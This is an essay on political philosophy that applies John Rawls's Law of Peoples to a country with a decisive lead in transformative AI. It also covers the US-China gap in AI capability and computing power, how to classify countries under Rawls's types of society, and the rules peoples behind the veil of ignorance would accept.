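# The Law of Peoples Applied to a State That Gains Transformative AI

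## Rawls's Society of Peoples and what a lead in transformative AI means

The Law of Peoples is a theory of how whole societies ought to treat one another. In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) set it out as a short list of principles on independence, treaties, war, human rights and aid, which he thought societies of very different cultures could all accept. His theory differs from both political realism, which holds that states struggle for power and wealth and always will, and cosmopolitanism, which holds that justice across borders concerns individuals, whatever country they live in. The members of his international order are *peoples*, meaning societies with governments of their own, common sympathies, and a moral character that limits how they pursue their interests.

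Rawls wrote nothing about artificial intelligence, but his theory can help judge what a state must not do to others, and what help it owes them, if it gains AI far more powerful than any other state has. Participants in American policy debates now treat this as a real possibility. Any conclusions about AI must be inferred from what Rawls wrote about trade, war, poverty and unequal strength, so his own claims come first.

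### One contract for citizens, another for peoples

Social contract theorists hold that political rules are just when the people who live under them would agree to them in fair conditions. Rawls describes his agreements as hypothetical and nonhistorical, and uses them to work out which rules are fair.

His version of the idea, which he introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is the original position. Representatives choose the basic rules of a society on behalf of its citizens from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing those citizens' wealth, talents, religion or philosophy of life. A representative who knew that he spoke for the rich might press for low taxes, but one who does not know has to look for rules acceptable from any position. Rawls thinks they would choose a liberal constitution that gives basic rights and liberties priority over the general good and ensures that every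 citizen has enough means to use them. The rules must also satisfy what he calls the criterion of reciprocity. Whoever proposes terms must think it reasonable for the others to accept them as free and equal citizens, and not because they are weak or manipulated. This criterion will matter a good deal for a state with overwhelming technology, since such a state could get others to accept almost any terms.

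The citizens' contract covers one society, which Rawls imagines as closed. People enter it by birth and leave it by death, and it needs no army. To decide how that society should behave towards others, he uses the original position again, with each representative now speaking for a whole people. Under the conditions in §3.2, the representatives do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to other peoples, its natural resources, its level of economic development, "or other such information". They do know that their society has conditions good enough for constitutional democracy. Liberal peoples first make this agreement among themselves, and Rawls then argues that certain non-liberal peoples would accept the same terms.

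Rawls does not list a lead in AI among the facts hidden from the peoples' representatives. But such a lead is plainly a matter of relative strength and economic development, which he does list, so by inference the representatives would not know whether their people held it. A people that turned out to hold the lead would be bound by rules chosen by representatives who had to allow for the possibility that their own people lacked it.

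The peoples' agreement is also narrower in scope than the citizens'. Citizens' representatives compare whole theories of justice, such as liberal principles and utilitarianism, the view that the best rules are those that produce the most welfare. Peoples' representatives instead start from principles that Rawls takes from the history and practice of international law, see no reason to depart from them, and argue about how to interpret them. Rawls rules out utilitarianism in §4.4 because no people would accept as a first principle that gains to another people can outweigh hardships to itself. The representatives protect their people's fundamental interests, which are its safety and territory, its free institutions, the well-being of its citizens, and a proper self-respect. A people shows this self-respect by insisting that others recognise it as an equal. Rawls thinks it crucial that a just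 people willingly grants others the same recognition.

This is why Rawls avoids the word "states". In the three centuries after the Thirty Years' War, international law gave states a right to go to war in pursuit of policy and wide freedom to treat their own populations as they wished. Rawls rejects both powers. He also thinks that a state, as most theorists of international politics describe it, lacks the right motives. If it ignores reciprocity and cares mainly about power, prestige and relative economic strength, the difference between it and a people is, in his word, "enormous". A government in an AI race is trying to increase its relative economic strength, so whether a leading country counts as a people or a state will depend on what else motivates it and on the limits it accepts.

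In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a *foedus pacificum*, a league of peace among states that keep their independence. Rawls follows Kant in rejecting a world government, which he expects would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife as regions and peoples sought their freedom. It seems to follow that a state that used its lead in AI to govern everyone else would bring about what both men feared, even if its intentions were good.

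In §58 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls extended the social contract only far enough to judge the aims and limits of just war. He began to think about a fuller account in the late 1980s and gave a lecture titled "The Law of Peoples" in Oxford on 12 February 1993. He was never satisfied with the published lecture, which tried to cover too much and was open to misinterpretation. In April 1995 he gave three seminars at Princeton, which he rewrote in 1997 and 1998 as the book published in 1999. He notes that since the Second World War international law has tended to limit a state's right to wage war to self-defence and collective security, and to restrict what a government may do at home. He wanted a theory that would fit these changes and give a reason for them.

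### Five kinds of society

In his introduction Rawls sorts societies into five types. *Liberal peoples* live under reasonably just constitutional democracies. *Decent peoples* are not liberal, but they are not aggressive, they honour human rights, and they give their members a substantial role in political decisions, for example through associations and groups that the government consults. His example is an invented Muslim country, "Kazanistan". Liberal and decent peoples together are the *well-ordered* peoples. The *Society of Peoples* consists of all the peoples that follow the Law of Peoples in their dealings with one another.

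The remaining types of society are not well-ordered. *Outlaw states* refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples, either through aggression or by violating human rights. *Burdened societies* are not aggressive, but their history, economy or social conditions make it difficult or impossible for them to establish a liberal or decent regime. *Benevolent absolutisms* honour human rights but deny their members a meaningful say in political decisions. Rawls does little more than define this last type, which is a problem here because a technologically advanced country could plausibly fit it.

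None of these definitions depends on how strong a society is, so "leading AI power" is not a sixth type. A leader could be liberal, decent, outlaw or benevolently absolutist. Only a burdened society is unlikely to lead, because it lacks the skills or resources to do so.

Rawls also uses these types to divide his subject into *ideal* and *nonideal theory*. Ideal theory concerns peoples that are willing to comply with fair rules and whose circumstances let them do so. In it, Rawls works out what liberal peoples would agree to and then whether decent peoples would agree to the same. Nonideal theory covers cases where those conditions do not hold. One branch, on noncompliance, concerns what well-ordered peoples may do to defend themselves against outlaw states. The other, on unfavourable conditions, concerns what they owe to burdened societies. Ideal theory comes first because it supplies the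 aim. Rawls says that the Law of Peoples would fully achieve its purpose once every society had a liberal or a decent regime, "however unlikely that may be". He calls such a world a realistic utopia. Adapting a formula from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, he takes people as they are and laws as they might be.

Rawls's division between ideal and nonideal theory helps sort the questions facing a state that leads in transformative AI. What the state owes to other well-ordered peoples is mostly a matter of ideal theory. Nonideal theory applies if the state claims that a dangerous rival justifies harsher conduct, or if a poor and badly governed country asks it for help. In those cases, the answer depends on what kind of society the other country is.

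### The eight principles

Rawls states the principles in §4.1. In plain words they come to this:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect that.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and their other undertakings.
3. Peoples are equals, and take part in making any agreement that binds them.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. A people may defend itself, but may not start a war for any other reason.
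6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples keep to certain limits in the way they fight a war.
8. Peoples help others whose unfavourable conditions stand in the way of a just or decent regime.

He presents these principles as familiar and largely traditional, and admits that the list is incomplete. Peoples would add rules for forming federations, standards of fair trade, and provisions for mutual help in famine and drought. Some of the eight would be unnecessary in a world of well-ordered peoples, who would honour human rights anyway and have no wars to fight. Others need qualifying in a worse world. The fourth, non-intervention, has exceptions for outlaw states and grave violations of human rights, where Rawls allows other peoples to condemn a government and, in grave cases, to coerce it. He calls the eighth especially controversial. It is a duty with a target and a point at which it ends.

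None of the principles concerns how powerful a people may become. The equality in the third principle is equality of standing. Rawls expects larger and smaller peoples to make larger and smaller contributions to common institutions and to accept proportionate returns, and he expects their relative success to keep changing with political and economic trends. On Rawls's text, then, gaining a lead in AI breaks no rule by itself, though a leader could still break several through how it gained the lead or what it did next.

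A decisive technological lead, however, removes one of the two bases for peace that Rawls distinguishes in §5.1. Peace between countries can rest on a balance of forces, in which case it lasts only as long as the balance does. It can also be stable "for the right reasons", when peoples have honoured common rules for long enough to trust one another and keep the rules out of allegiance as well as advantage. If nothing but the balance had held the leader back, the weaker countries would now be safe only for as long as it suited the leader.

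Realists would say that only the power of other states ever holds a state back. Rawls discusses one of their favourite sources, the Greek historian Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that the weak have always been subject to the strong and that a sense of right has never stopped anyone from using superior strength. Rawls answers that constitutional democracies do not go to war with one another, and he attributes this to what their institutions lead citizens to want. His evidence comes from roughly comparable countries with something to gain from trade. It includes no clear case of a democracy without a serious competitor, so it is harder to say whether the pattern would hold for one.

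Rawls comes closest to discussing a decisive technology in a brief passage on nuclear weapons. He thinks liberal and decent peoples could easily ban such weapons among themselves but need to keep some so long as outlaw states exist. He leaves the question of how best to do this to expert knowledge, "which philosophy doesn't possess".

### How large the lead is in late 2026

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes economies and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Any AI with that effect counts, whatever its design or test scores. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, associates it with the intelligence of a "country of geniuses in a data center" and thinks this level may be close. A *leading AI power*, or leader, is a state whose government or firms hold a large lead in such AI. Firms matter here because companies build today's most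 capable models, whereas Rawls's peoples act through governments.

A national lead in AI has at least two parts, the quality of the best models and the amount of computing power available to train and run them. At the end of 2026, the two look very different.

The United States leads China in AI model quality by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many test results into one index of capability. On that index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts the current gap at six to seven months.

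Another widely quoted figure, a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, is compatible with a gap of several months on difficult work, because it reflects the preferences of people chatting with the models. The figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as The Next Web (2026) reported in April. It rests on scores from Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between rival answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so the percentage difference between them means little. The 39-point lead implies that users prefer the stronger model in about 56 comparisons out of 100, so they could barely tell the two apart.

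Another comparison is between closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It shows how long a new ability stays with its developers. On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at four months for general ability in May 2026 and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October.

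These figures matter most to the many states that have no leading developer. Such a state can run models about as capable as the best ones of a few months earlier for the price of the hardware, as long as someone keeps releasing them openly. The figures do not measure the gap between countries, since both countries release open models.

The gap looks different when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in a comparison dated 6 November 2026, gives Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. That implies well over a million for Colossus 2. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site in August 2024 was a Google facility with the equivalent of about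 80,000. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, two years later.

One pair of buildings cannot represent two countries, but national estimates also show an American lead. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing capacity for training AI. The institute also expects China's total capacity to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips, some of them rented from clouds abroad. Domestic production will not soon replace those chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and does not expect it to close the gap this decade. The main obstacle for now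 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

A 16-fold advantage in training capacity has given American companies a lead of about half a year. The lead is this small partly because each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last, so a lot of extra hardware yields a modest gain. The other reason is what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind one another. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. Ideas also leak through published research, conversation and espionage. By the same analysis, China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

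### The lead that the question supposes

A seven-month gap between AI systems that a paying customer can barely tell apart is a commercial advantage, but it does not let one state dictate to the rest. Asking what the Law of Peoples requires of an AI leader presupposes a larger advantage, so it would be a mistake to apply conclusions about that case directly to American policy in 2026.

The size of a lead in transformative AI is hard to express in months. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. Two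 years is short compared with the industrial revolution, which took generations to spread. But companies already use AI to help train its successors, and if that process speeds up, a lead of the same length will cover a much greater difference in ability. More computing power would widen the difference further, because a follower that matched the leader's best model with a sixteenth of the hardware could run far fewer copies of it.

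The hypothetical lead is better defined by what it allows. The leader has transformative AI, and others can neither reproduce it nor obtain it elsewhere in time to matter. While the lead lasts, their prosperity, and perhaps their safety, depends on the leader's decisions. This description already partly fits countries that buy both their chips and their best models from American companies. They depend on decisions made by others, although open-weight models give them an alternative that lags by a few months. The description would fit fully only if that alternative disappeared or fell much further behind.

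Judging such a leader by the Law of Peoples raises four questions, in order. The first is what kind of society leads, since Rawls expects a people, but not an outlaw state, to keep fair rules for their own sake. The second is what the eight principles require once the representatives behind the veil know that someone may hold transformative AI, but not who. The third is whether the leader has kept those principles in the pressure it puts on other governments, its influence over their citizens and its control of what they can buy. If it has not, and it pleads self-defence or emergency, the fourth is whether the plea fits the narrow exceptions Rawls allows.

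The duties to help become relevant only then. The open questions are which societies have a claim on the leader, when that claim lapses, and whether help should take the form of access to models, of chips and training, or of money. Cosmopolitans would also object, as they have to Rawls from the start, that a limited duty to help is too little when one country's fortune is so large and so much a matter of luck. If they are right, a leader could follow all eight principles and still owe the rest of the world a share of the gains.

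## Deciding what kind of society the leader is, and what kinds it faces

The duties of a state that leads in transformative AI depend on what kind of society it is and what kinds it is dealing with. Rawls's tests for classifying societies are fairly definite, but he seldom applied them to countries of his own day, so any classification of a country in 2026 is an inference from those tests.

### What separates a people from a state

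In §2.1, Rawls says that a liberal people's government may have faults, but citizens must control it through politics and elections, and it must protect their fundamental interests. A government fails this test if it becomes an autonomous agency pursuing its own bureaucratic ambitions, or if it takes direction from large concentrations of private and corporate power that are hidden from the public and accountable to almost nobody.

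A people shows its moral character by offering others fair terms and keeping to them as long as it can count on the others to do the same. A state has other interests, which Rawls says in §2.3 include converting other societies to its religion, enlarging its empire, winning territory, and gaining prestige and relative economic strength.

Almost every government wants its economy to grow, so the important word in discussing economic strength is "relative". A country can become richer alongside its neighbours, but one that wants to be richer than they are gains from their failures as well as its own success. Rawls borrows the idea of "satisfied" peoples from the French thinker Raymond Aron. Such peoples do not try to extend their territory, rule other populations or spread their institutions, and their self-respect makes "no essential reference to their being superior or inferior to other peoples"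 (§5.2).

Wanting a lead in AI does not by itself make a country a state in Rawls's sense. A people might want the lead for its own safety, because an aggressive rival would otherwise have it. A country that wants the lead in order to rank first or dictate terms is acting as a state. Outsiders cannot observe motives, so the best evidence is what a country does when a fair rule would reduce its lead.

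In §13.2 Rawls writes that a liberal society cannot justly require its citizens to fight for wealth, natural resources, power or empire, and that when a society pursues these interests, "it becomes an outlaw state". Because the sentence comes from a discussion of war, it most naturally applies to fighting for these ends, not to ordinary commercial rivalry. On this reading, a leader would become an outlaw state if it used autonomous weapons to seize another country's mines, but not if it outsold its competitors. In a footnote to the same passage, Rawls adds that so-called liberal societies sometimes do fight for these ends, "but that only shows they may act wrongly". He does not explain how much wrongdoing turns a liberal society into an outlaw state.

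### The United States

The United States has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, so it broadly passes the institutional test. It does less well on the longer list in §5.3, where Rawls argues that a constitutional democracy will be stable for the right reasons only if it has fair equality of opportunity, a decent distribution of income and wealth, government as the employer of last resort, basic health care for all, and public financing of elections and public information about policy. The United States does not guarantee health care to all citizens, and private donors pay for most election campaigns. Rawls complained in a footnote that with such funding Congress becomes a chamber "in which laws are bought and sold".

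Transformative AI would make this list harder to satisfy. If AI replaced a large share of human work and the owners of the AI kept most of the gains, the leading country could lose both its decent distribution of wealth and its secure employment within a few years, which would make it less of a people in Rawls's sense.

Official papers on American strategy contain several aims from Rawls's list for states, all of them about America's rank relative to other countries. The first goal stated in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is for America to remain the world's strongest, richest and most powerful country for decades. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. In June 2026 President Trump promised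 "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Other passages are much closer to the Law of Peoples. In the same strategy, the White House rejects global domination as an "ill-fated concept", sets a high bar for intervening abroad, quotes the Declaration of Independence on the "separate and equal station" of nations, and seeks trade based on mutual benefit and respect. The language of the AI plan is also less conclusive than it first seems, because dominance in a technology is different from dominion over other countries.

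The White House writes that American agreements with weaker countries in the Western Hemisphere must be sole-source contracts for American companies, especially with the countries that depend on the United States most, over which it has "the most leverage". Rawls's criterion of reciprocity rules out terms that a country accepts only because it is weak, yet the White House treats weakness as a reason to press for them. In Rawls's terms, it is bargaining as a state rather than as a people. A large lead in transformative AI would put many more countries in the same weak position.

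A state's conduct counts for more than its strategy papers in deciding what kind of society it is. Rawls says that the United States overturned democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran through covert operations, which were prompted by monopolistic and oligarchic interests and carried out without the public's knowledge. Rivalry with the Soviet Union made it easy to present these weak countries as dangers. More recently, in January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and took him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said afterwards that American oil companies would repair the country's oil industry. If access to oil was a reason for the operation, the operation comes close to what §13.2 condemns. Even if the reason was to arrest a drug trafficker, as the administration said, the operation still has to meet the limits on intervention and self-defence.

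American conduct on AI itself is harder to classify. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. *What is WAICO?*, an article in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, reports that on 12 June 2026 Washington extended export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A people may keep dangerous goods from an aggressive rival, so either type of society could impose such controls. That does not settle whether the controls are fair to the countries they affect.

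On this evidence, the United States is a liberal people by its constitution, but it also pursues several of the aims of a state, sometimes by force.

### China

China is not a liberal people, because the Communist Party chooses the country's leaders and allows no other party to compete for power. It could still be a decent people under the two criteria Rawls gives in §8.2. First, a decent society has no aggressive aims and seeks any wider influence in ways that leave other societies independent. Second, its law must secure human rights for everyone, impose real moral duties rather than mere commands, and rest on a sincere belief among judges and officials that it serves the common good. These rights include life, personal property, equal treatment of similar cases, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to protect religion and thought.

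Rawls also requires a decent consultation hierarchy, through which members take part in politics. Each person belongs to a group with a representative body, and members may dissent at some point in the process. The government must take the dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Dissenters who find the reply unsatisfactory may protest again. If officials refuse to listen because they think the dissenters are incompetent, Rawls calls the regime paternalistic.

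China's AI diplomacy does well on the first criterion. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an international public good, gives the United Nations the main role in governing it, and includes respect for national sovereignty and help for the Global South. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", a view that any representative behind Rawls's veil of ignorance could share.

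But China is behind in AI, and a country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader. Its proposals would be better evidence of what kind of society it is if it kept to them after taking the lead. China's stress on sovereignty is also ambiguous, since it could include a government's traditional freedom to treat its own population as it likes, which Rawls rejects. American policy has moved in the same direction. The White House now says other countries' affairs concern the United States only when they directly threaten its interests, whereas Rawls wants every just or decent people to make promoting human rights a fixed concern of its foreign policy.

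Taiwan is a harder test of China's aims. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, which it would regard as an internal matter. Rawls defines a people by its government, common sympathies and moral character, not by whether other countries recognise it. Taiwan elects its own government and most of its inhabitants want to remain self-governing, so it has a strong claim to be a people, and a war to absorb it would be aggression.

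China's treatment of its own population weighs most heavily against calling it decent. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejected the finding. If the finding is right, China is an outlaw state under a note to §13.1, where Rawls applies that term to states that violate the human rights of certain minorities as a matter of policy, even if they do not threaten their neighbours. China also seems to fail the test of consultation, which requires a conscientious reply to dissent. Its courts sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison after he helped to draft a petition for constitutional democracy.

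A strict reader of Rawls could therefore call the United States an outlaw state for its use of force abroad, and China one for its treatment of minorities at home. That label would not entitle anyone to attack either country, because Rawls tightly limits the use of force against outlaw states.

### Companies whose best models are secret

Companies build and use AI models before releasing them, so the best existing models are usually stronger than any the public knows about. A company with transformative AI that no outsider had seen would hold power that few governments could match. It still could not be a people in Rawls's sense, because it has no citizens or territory, and its shareholders and customers do not share a government. Rawls gives companies no representatives in the second original position. This leaves open how such a company would affect the standing of the country it operates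 in.

Rawls's test in §2.1 combines private direction of policy, secrecy and lack of accountability. Secrecy alone is not enough, since arms manufacturers keep secrets under government contracts that governments can still cancel. The danger is greater when officials depend on a company for advice about a technology that only the company understands. Elections would continue, but neither voters nor the people they elected could judge the advice.

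In 2026, the American military relies on AI companies while the government tries to limit the risks of doing so. The White House's June memorandum requires national security agencies to buy from several suppliers and to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes these measures as protection against relying too much on contractors with agendas of their own. They are needed because the reliance is already considerable. In May, eight AI companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

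Civilian oversight is looser. In late September Trump said that he and six companies had signed a "constitution" with standards for how the companies police their own technology (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International). In October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to consider whether federal law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. It has 120 days to report to him, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* in the Hindustan Times. As long as companies mostly write their own rules and choose what to disclose, the public has to rely on their accounts of what their strongest models can do.

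Firmer control by the executive would solve only part of the problem, because Rawls asks for control by citizens. The memorandum forbids the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and the White House traces the military chain of command back to the democratic process, but part of the policy is in a classified annex. A government normally needs the cooperation of many thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom will refuse an unlawful order or tell the press about it. A government that could do the same work with AI would need far fewer of them. It could be free of corporate influence and still become the autonomous agency that Rawls warns about. In China, this danger is more likely than corporate influence, because the Party has more power over companies than they have over it.

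Rawls says in §5.4 that explaining why England and France wanted colonies would require studying the chartered trading companies to which the Crown gave monopolies, such as the East India Company. A government that protected one AI company as a national champion and shaped its foreign policy to win markets for it would repeat this arrangement.

### Classing the other countries

A leader would have to classify every country it deals with, and Rawls's definitions suggest an order for doing so. It would first check whether the country is an outlaw state, meaning one that wages wars of interest or violates human rights as a matter of policy. If not, it would ask whether citizens control the government through elections and, if they do not, whether members at least have a real say through consultation. Only the remaining countries can be benevolent absolutisms or burdened societies.

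Wealth, alliances and technical ability matter only at that last step, and only if a lack of resources keeps a society from governing itself decently. India is poor by the standards of rich democracies and relies on foreign chips, but it elects its governments, and Rawls says in §15.1 that a well-ordered society need not be wealthy. Falling behind in AI would not make India a burdened society. Its alliances don't change its classification either. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure technology supply chains, and it also belongs to BRICS, with which China plans an AI centre. A leader that treated India as a client because India needs chips would deny a liberal people its equal standing.

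The United Arab Emirates is rich and invests heavily in AI, but is harder to classify. The rulers of its seven emirates choose the president. Its Federal National Council can advise on laws, and the government allows no political parties. If the council gives members of society a real hearing, the country might be decent; otherwise it is at best a benevolent absolutism. Most residents are foreign workers, whom the council does not represent. Rawls imagined societies that people enter only by birth, so he gives little guidance on whether consulting a minority of residents is enough. In §13.2 he grants a benevolent absolutism the right to defend itself, but he does not settle whether it has an equal part in making common rules.

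Myanmar fits two of Rawls's types, the outlaw state and the burdened society. Its army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017 and overthrew an elected government in 2021. The country is also poor and has been fighting civil wars for decades. In his note on states that persecute minorities, Rawls assumes that they do not suffer from unfavourable conditions, but Myanmar does. It makes sense to class the regime and the society separately. Rawls does something similar in §14.1, where he holds an outlaw state's leaders, but not its civilians, responsible for its wars. A leader could then refuse to supply the army with AI for surveillance without concluding that the rest of the population had no claim to help.

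### The objection that few real countries fit

Critics can say that these cases show a fault in the types themselves. Almost no country fully fits the description of a liberal people, Rawls's only developed example of a decent people is imaginary, and the most powerful countries have features of several types. Rawls concedes that if common sympathies required a shared language, history and political culture, countries would seldom if ever have them, because conquest and migration have mixed their populations. He starts from the simple case, in which citizens do share these things, and hopes that his principles will extend to others.

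The looseness also weakens Rawls's argument for peace. He says in §5.4 that where democratic peace fails, he expects to find failures in the democracy's supporting institutions. Every real democracy has some of these failures, so a defender of the theory could explain away any war by pointing to them. This is a good reason not to rely on a leader's democratic constitution as evidence that it will behave peacefully.

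The best reply is that the types are standards for judging conduct, which a country can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Rawls supports this reading when he states his hypothesis about democratic peace in terms of how far each society meets the conditions, and when he calls a people's government only "reasonably just". In a note on responsibility for war, he also says that a well-ordered people with "somewhat dirty hands" can still have the right to defend itself. Read this way, the theory can be applied by judging whether a people could adopt a particular policy, such as sole-source contracts for dependent countries, without finally deciding whether the United States is a people.

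Treating a society's status as a matter of degree creates a problem, because some of Rawls's rules need a yes or no answer, above all the rule that only certain societies may face sanctions or force. It helps to ask whether a country can still notice and correct its own wrongs. The coups that Rawls blames on American business interests escaped public criticism because the public did not know about them. A leader whose courts, press and legislature can examine what it does with AI has a better claim to count as a people that is acting wrongly than one that hides the same acts.

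If the leader decided what kind of society it and its rivals were, it would have an obvious interest in classing itself as a people and its rivals as outlaws. In §13.3 Rawls proposes that well-ordered peoples form a common opinion of other regimes through a shared forum, either within the United Nations or in separate alliances. Neither Pax Silica nor China's new organisation could do this impartially, because a contender for the lead founded each of them. A forum would carry more weight if countries with no prospect of leading had a large part in it, and if it examined the conduct of the leader as well as its rivals.

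## Working out the rules peoples would accept if any of them might lead

A forum that examined the leader as well as its rivals would need rules that all of them had reason to accept. Rawls looks for such rules in the second original position. He never asked what the peoples' representatives would decide about a technology that could put one people far ahead of the rest, so the answer has to come from how he sets up their choice and the reasons he gives them.

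### What the parties know and want

Rawls calls the representatives "parties", and in §3.2 he checks that their situation has five features. The parties stand in the same relation to one another, so none has a bargaining advantage. They are rational, meaning they choose what best serves their own people. They discuss the right subject, the rules that govern relations between peoples. The veil keeps out unsuitable reasons, such as a wish to profit from superior strength. Finally, they work from their people's fundamental interests, which for a liberal people come from the idea of justice it already follows at home. Rawls conjectures that "you and I, here and now", as citizens of liberal societies, would accept the resulting principles as fair, though he says there can be no guarantee.

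The parties protect interests such as their peoples' independence, security and free institutions. These interests do not include becoming as rich as possible or doing better than other peoples, so a party has no reason to gamble its people's independence on the chance of leading the world in AI. Someone representing a state, in Rawls's sense, might well take that gamble.

A decent people could have particular reason to fear a liberal leader. In §7.2 Rawls rejects the idea that liberal foreign policy should gradually push every society towards liberalism, and he expects a decent people to resent being pushed and so to reform less readily. A decent people's representative would refuse any rule that let a liberal leader use AI to remake other societies, even with good intentions.

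None of the parties represents a burdened society. They know that their own societies enjoy reasonably favourable conditions, so a burdened society benefits only from the duties that better-placed peoples accept towards it. Transformative AI makes those favourable conditions less secure. If foreign AI took over most of a country's export industries, a well-ordered people could lose its tax revenue, and perhaps eventually its ability to run decent institutions. Rawls does not discuss that possibility, but it would give the parties a self-interested reason to care about the duty of assistance.

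The parties' rejection of utilitarianism also limits what a leader may do. Suppose a rule raised the leader's annual income by $20 trillion and lowered that of ten other peoples by $1 trillion each. A utilitarian would count a net gain of $10 trillion and, other things being equal, approve, but a party that might represent one of the ten would reject the rule.

Some arguments for racing to build advanced AI depend on adding up gains and losses across peoples. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that anyone who judges by the interests of the whole world, and thinks a particular country morally ought to race, must assume that its victory would be much better for the world. Rawls's parties would want to know what happens to the peoples harmed by that victory. They would be more receptive to a country that raced to keep the technology from an aggressive state, since all peoples have an interest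 in security.

### Three rules for a leader

Suppose the parties also learn that one people may gain transformative AI well ahead of the others, though nobody knows which. They may know in general terms that few countries have the means to do so. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A party that knew those shares, but not which country it represented, would expect that country to be a follower.

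It is unclear whether the parties may calculate such odds. Rawls forbids it in the citizens' original position. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, points out that in the peoples' version Rawls leaves open how the parties should weigh interests against one another, within one people or between several. This matters little here, because a party that calculates will expect to follow, and a party that cannot calculate has to ask whether it could accept the rule in every position its people might occupy, including that of a follower.

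Three possible rules would affect those positions as follows.

| Rule | The leader | Other well-ordered peoples | A burdened society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader does as it likes | Keeps all its gains and its freedom of action, but is safe only while it stays ahead | Have independence, security and equal standing only as long as the leader allows | May get nothing, or get help in exchange for its independence |
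| Restraint plus assistance | Keeps most of its gains, gives up domination and pays for some help | Keep their independence and institutions, but may be much poorer than the leader | Gets help until it can run decent institutions |
| Equal sharing | Stays independent, but hands over a large part of its gains indefinitely | Become much richer, but may depend on payments they do not control | Gets large sums, which may not produce decent institutions |

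The first rule fails even if the leader behaves well. A follower whose hospitals, banks and army run on the leader's AI cannot be sure of its independence if the leader may lawfully withdraw the service or turn it against the follower. A burdened society could be worse off. Colonial powers needed the labour and raw materials of the places they ruled, but an economy run by AI might need neither, according to *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026). A leader free to do as it liked might ignore poor countries, which would have nothing left to bargain with.

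Equal sharing is harder to dismiss. The parties care about their citizens' well-being, and a party that expected its people to follow rather than lead would see that equal shares made its citizens better off. Rawls answers that a people needs enough wealth to support just institutions but has no fundamental interest in more. He also wants peoples to decide for themselves how far their wealth and power will differ (§4.3). Citizens might have a claim to a larger share as individuals, but the parties do not represent individuals.

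Restraint plus assistance is the rule that no party has a decisive reason to refuse. The leader gives up only what Rawls denies to every people anyway, and the assistance it provides eventually ends. The rule is weakest for the followers, because it works only if a country can be much poorer than the leader and still be independent. That was a fair assumption about Belgium and the United States in 1999, but it may not be for a country that can't defend its own computer networks without the leader's models.

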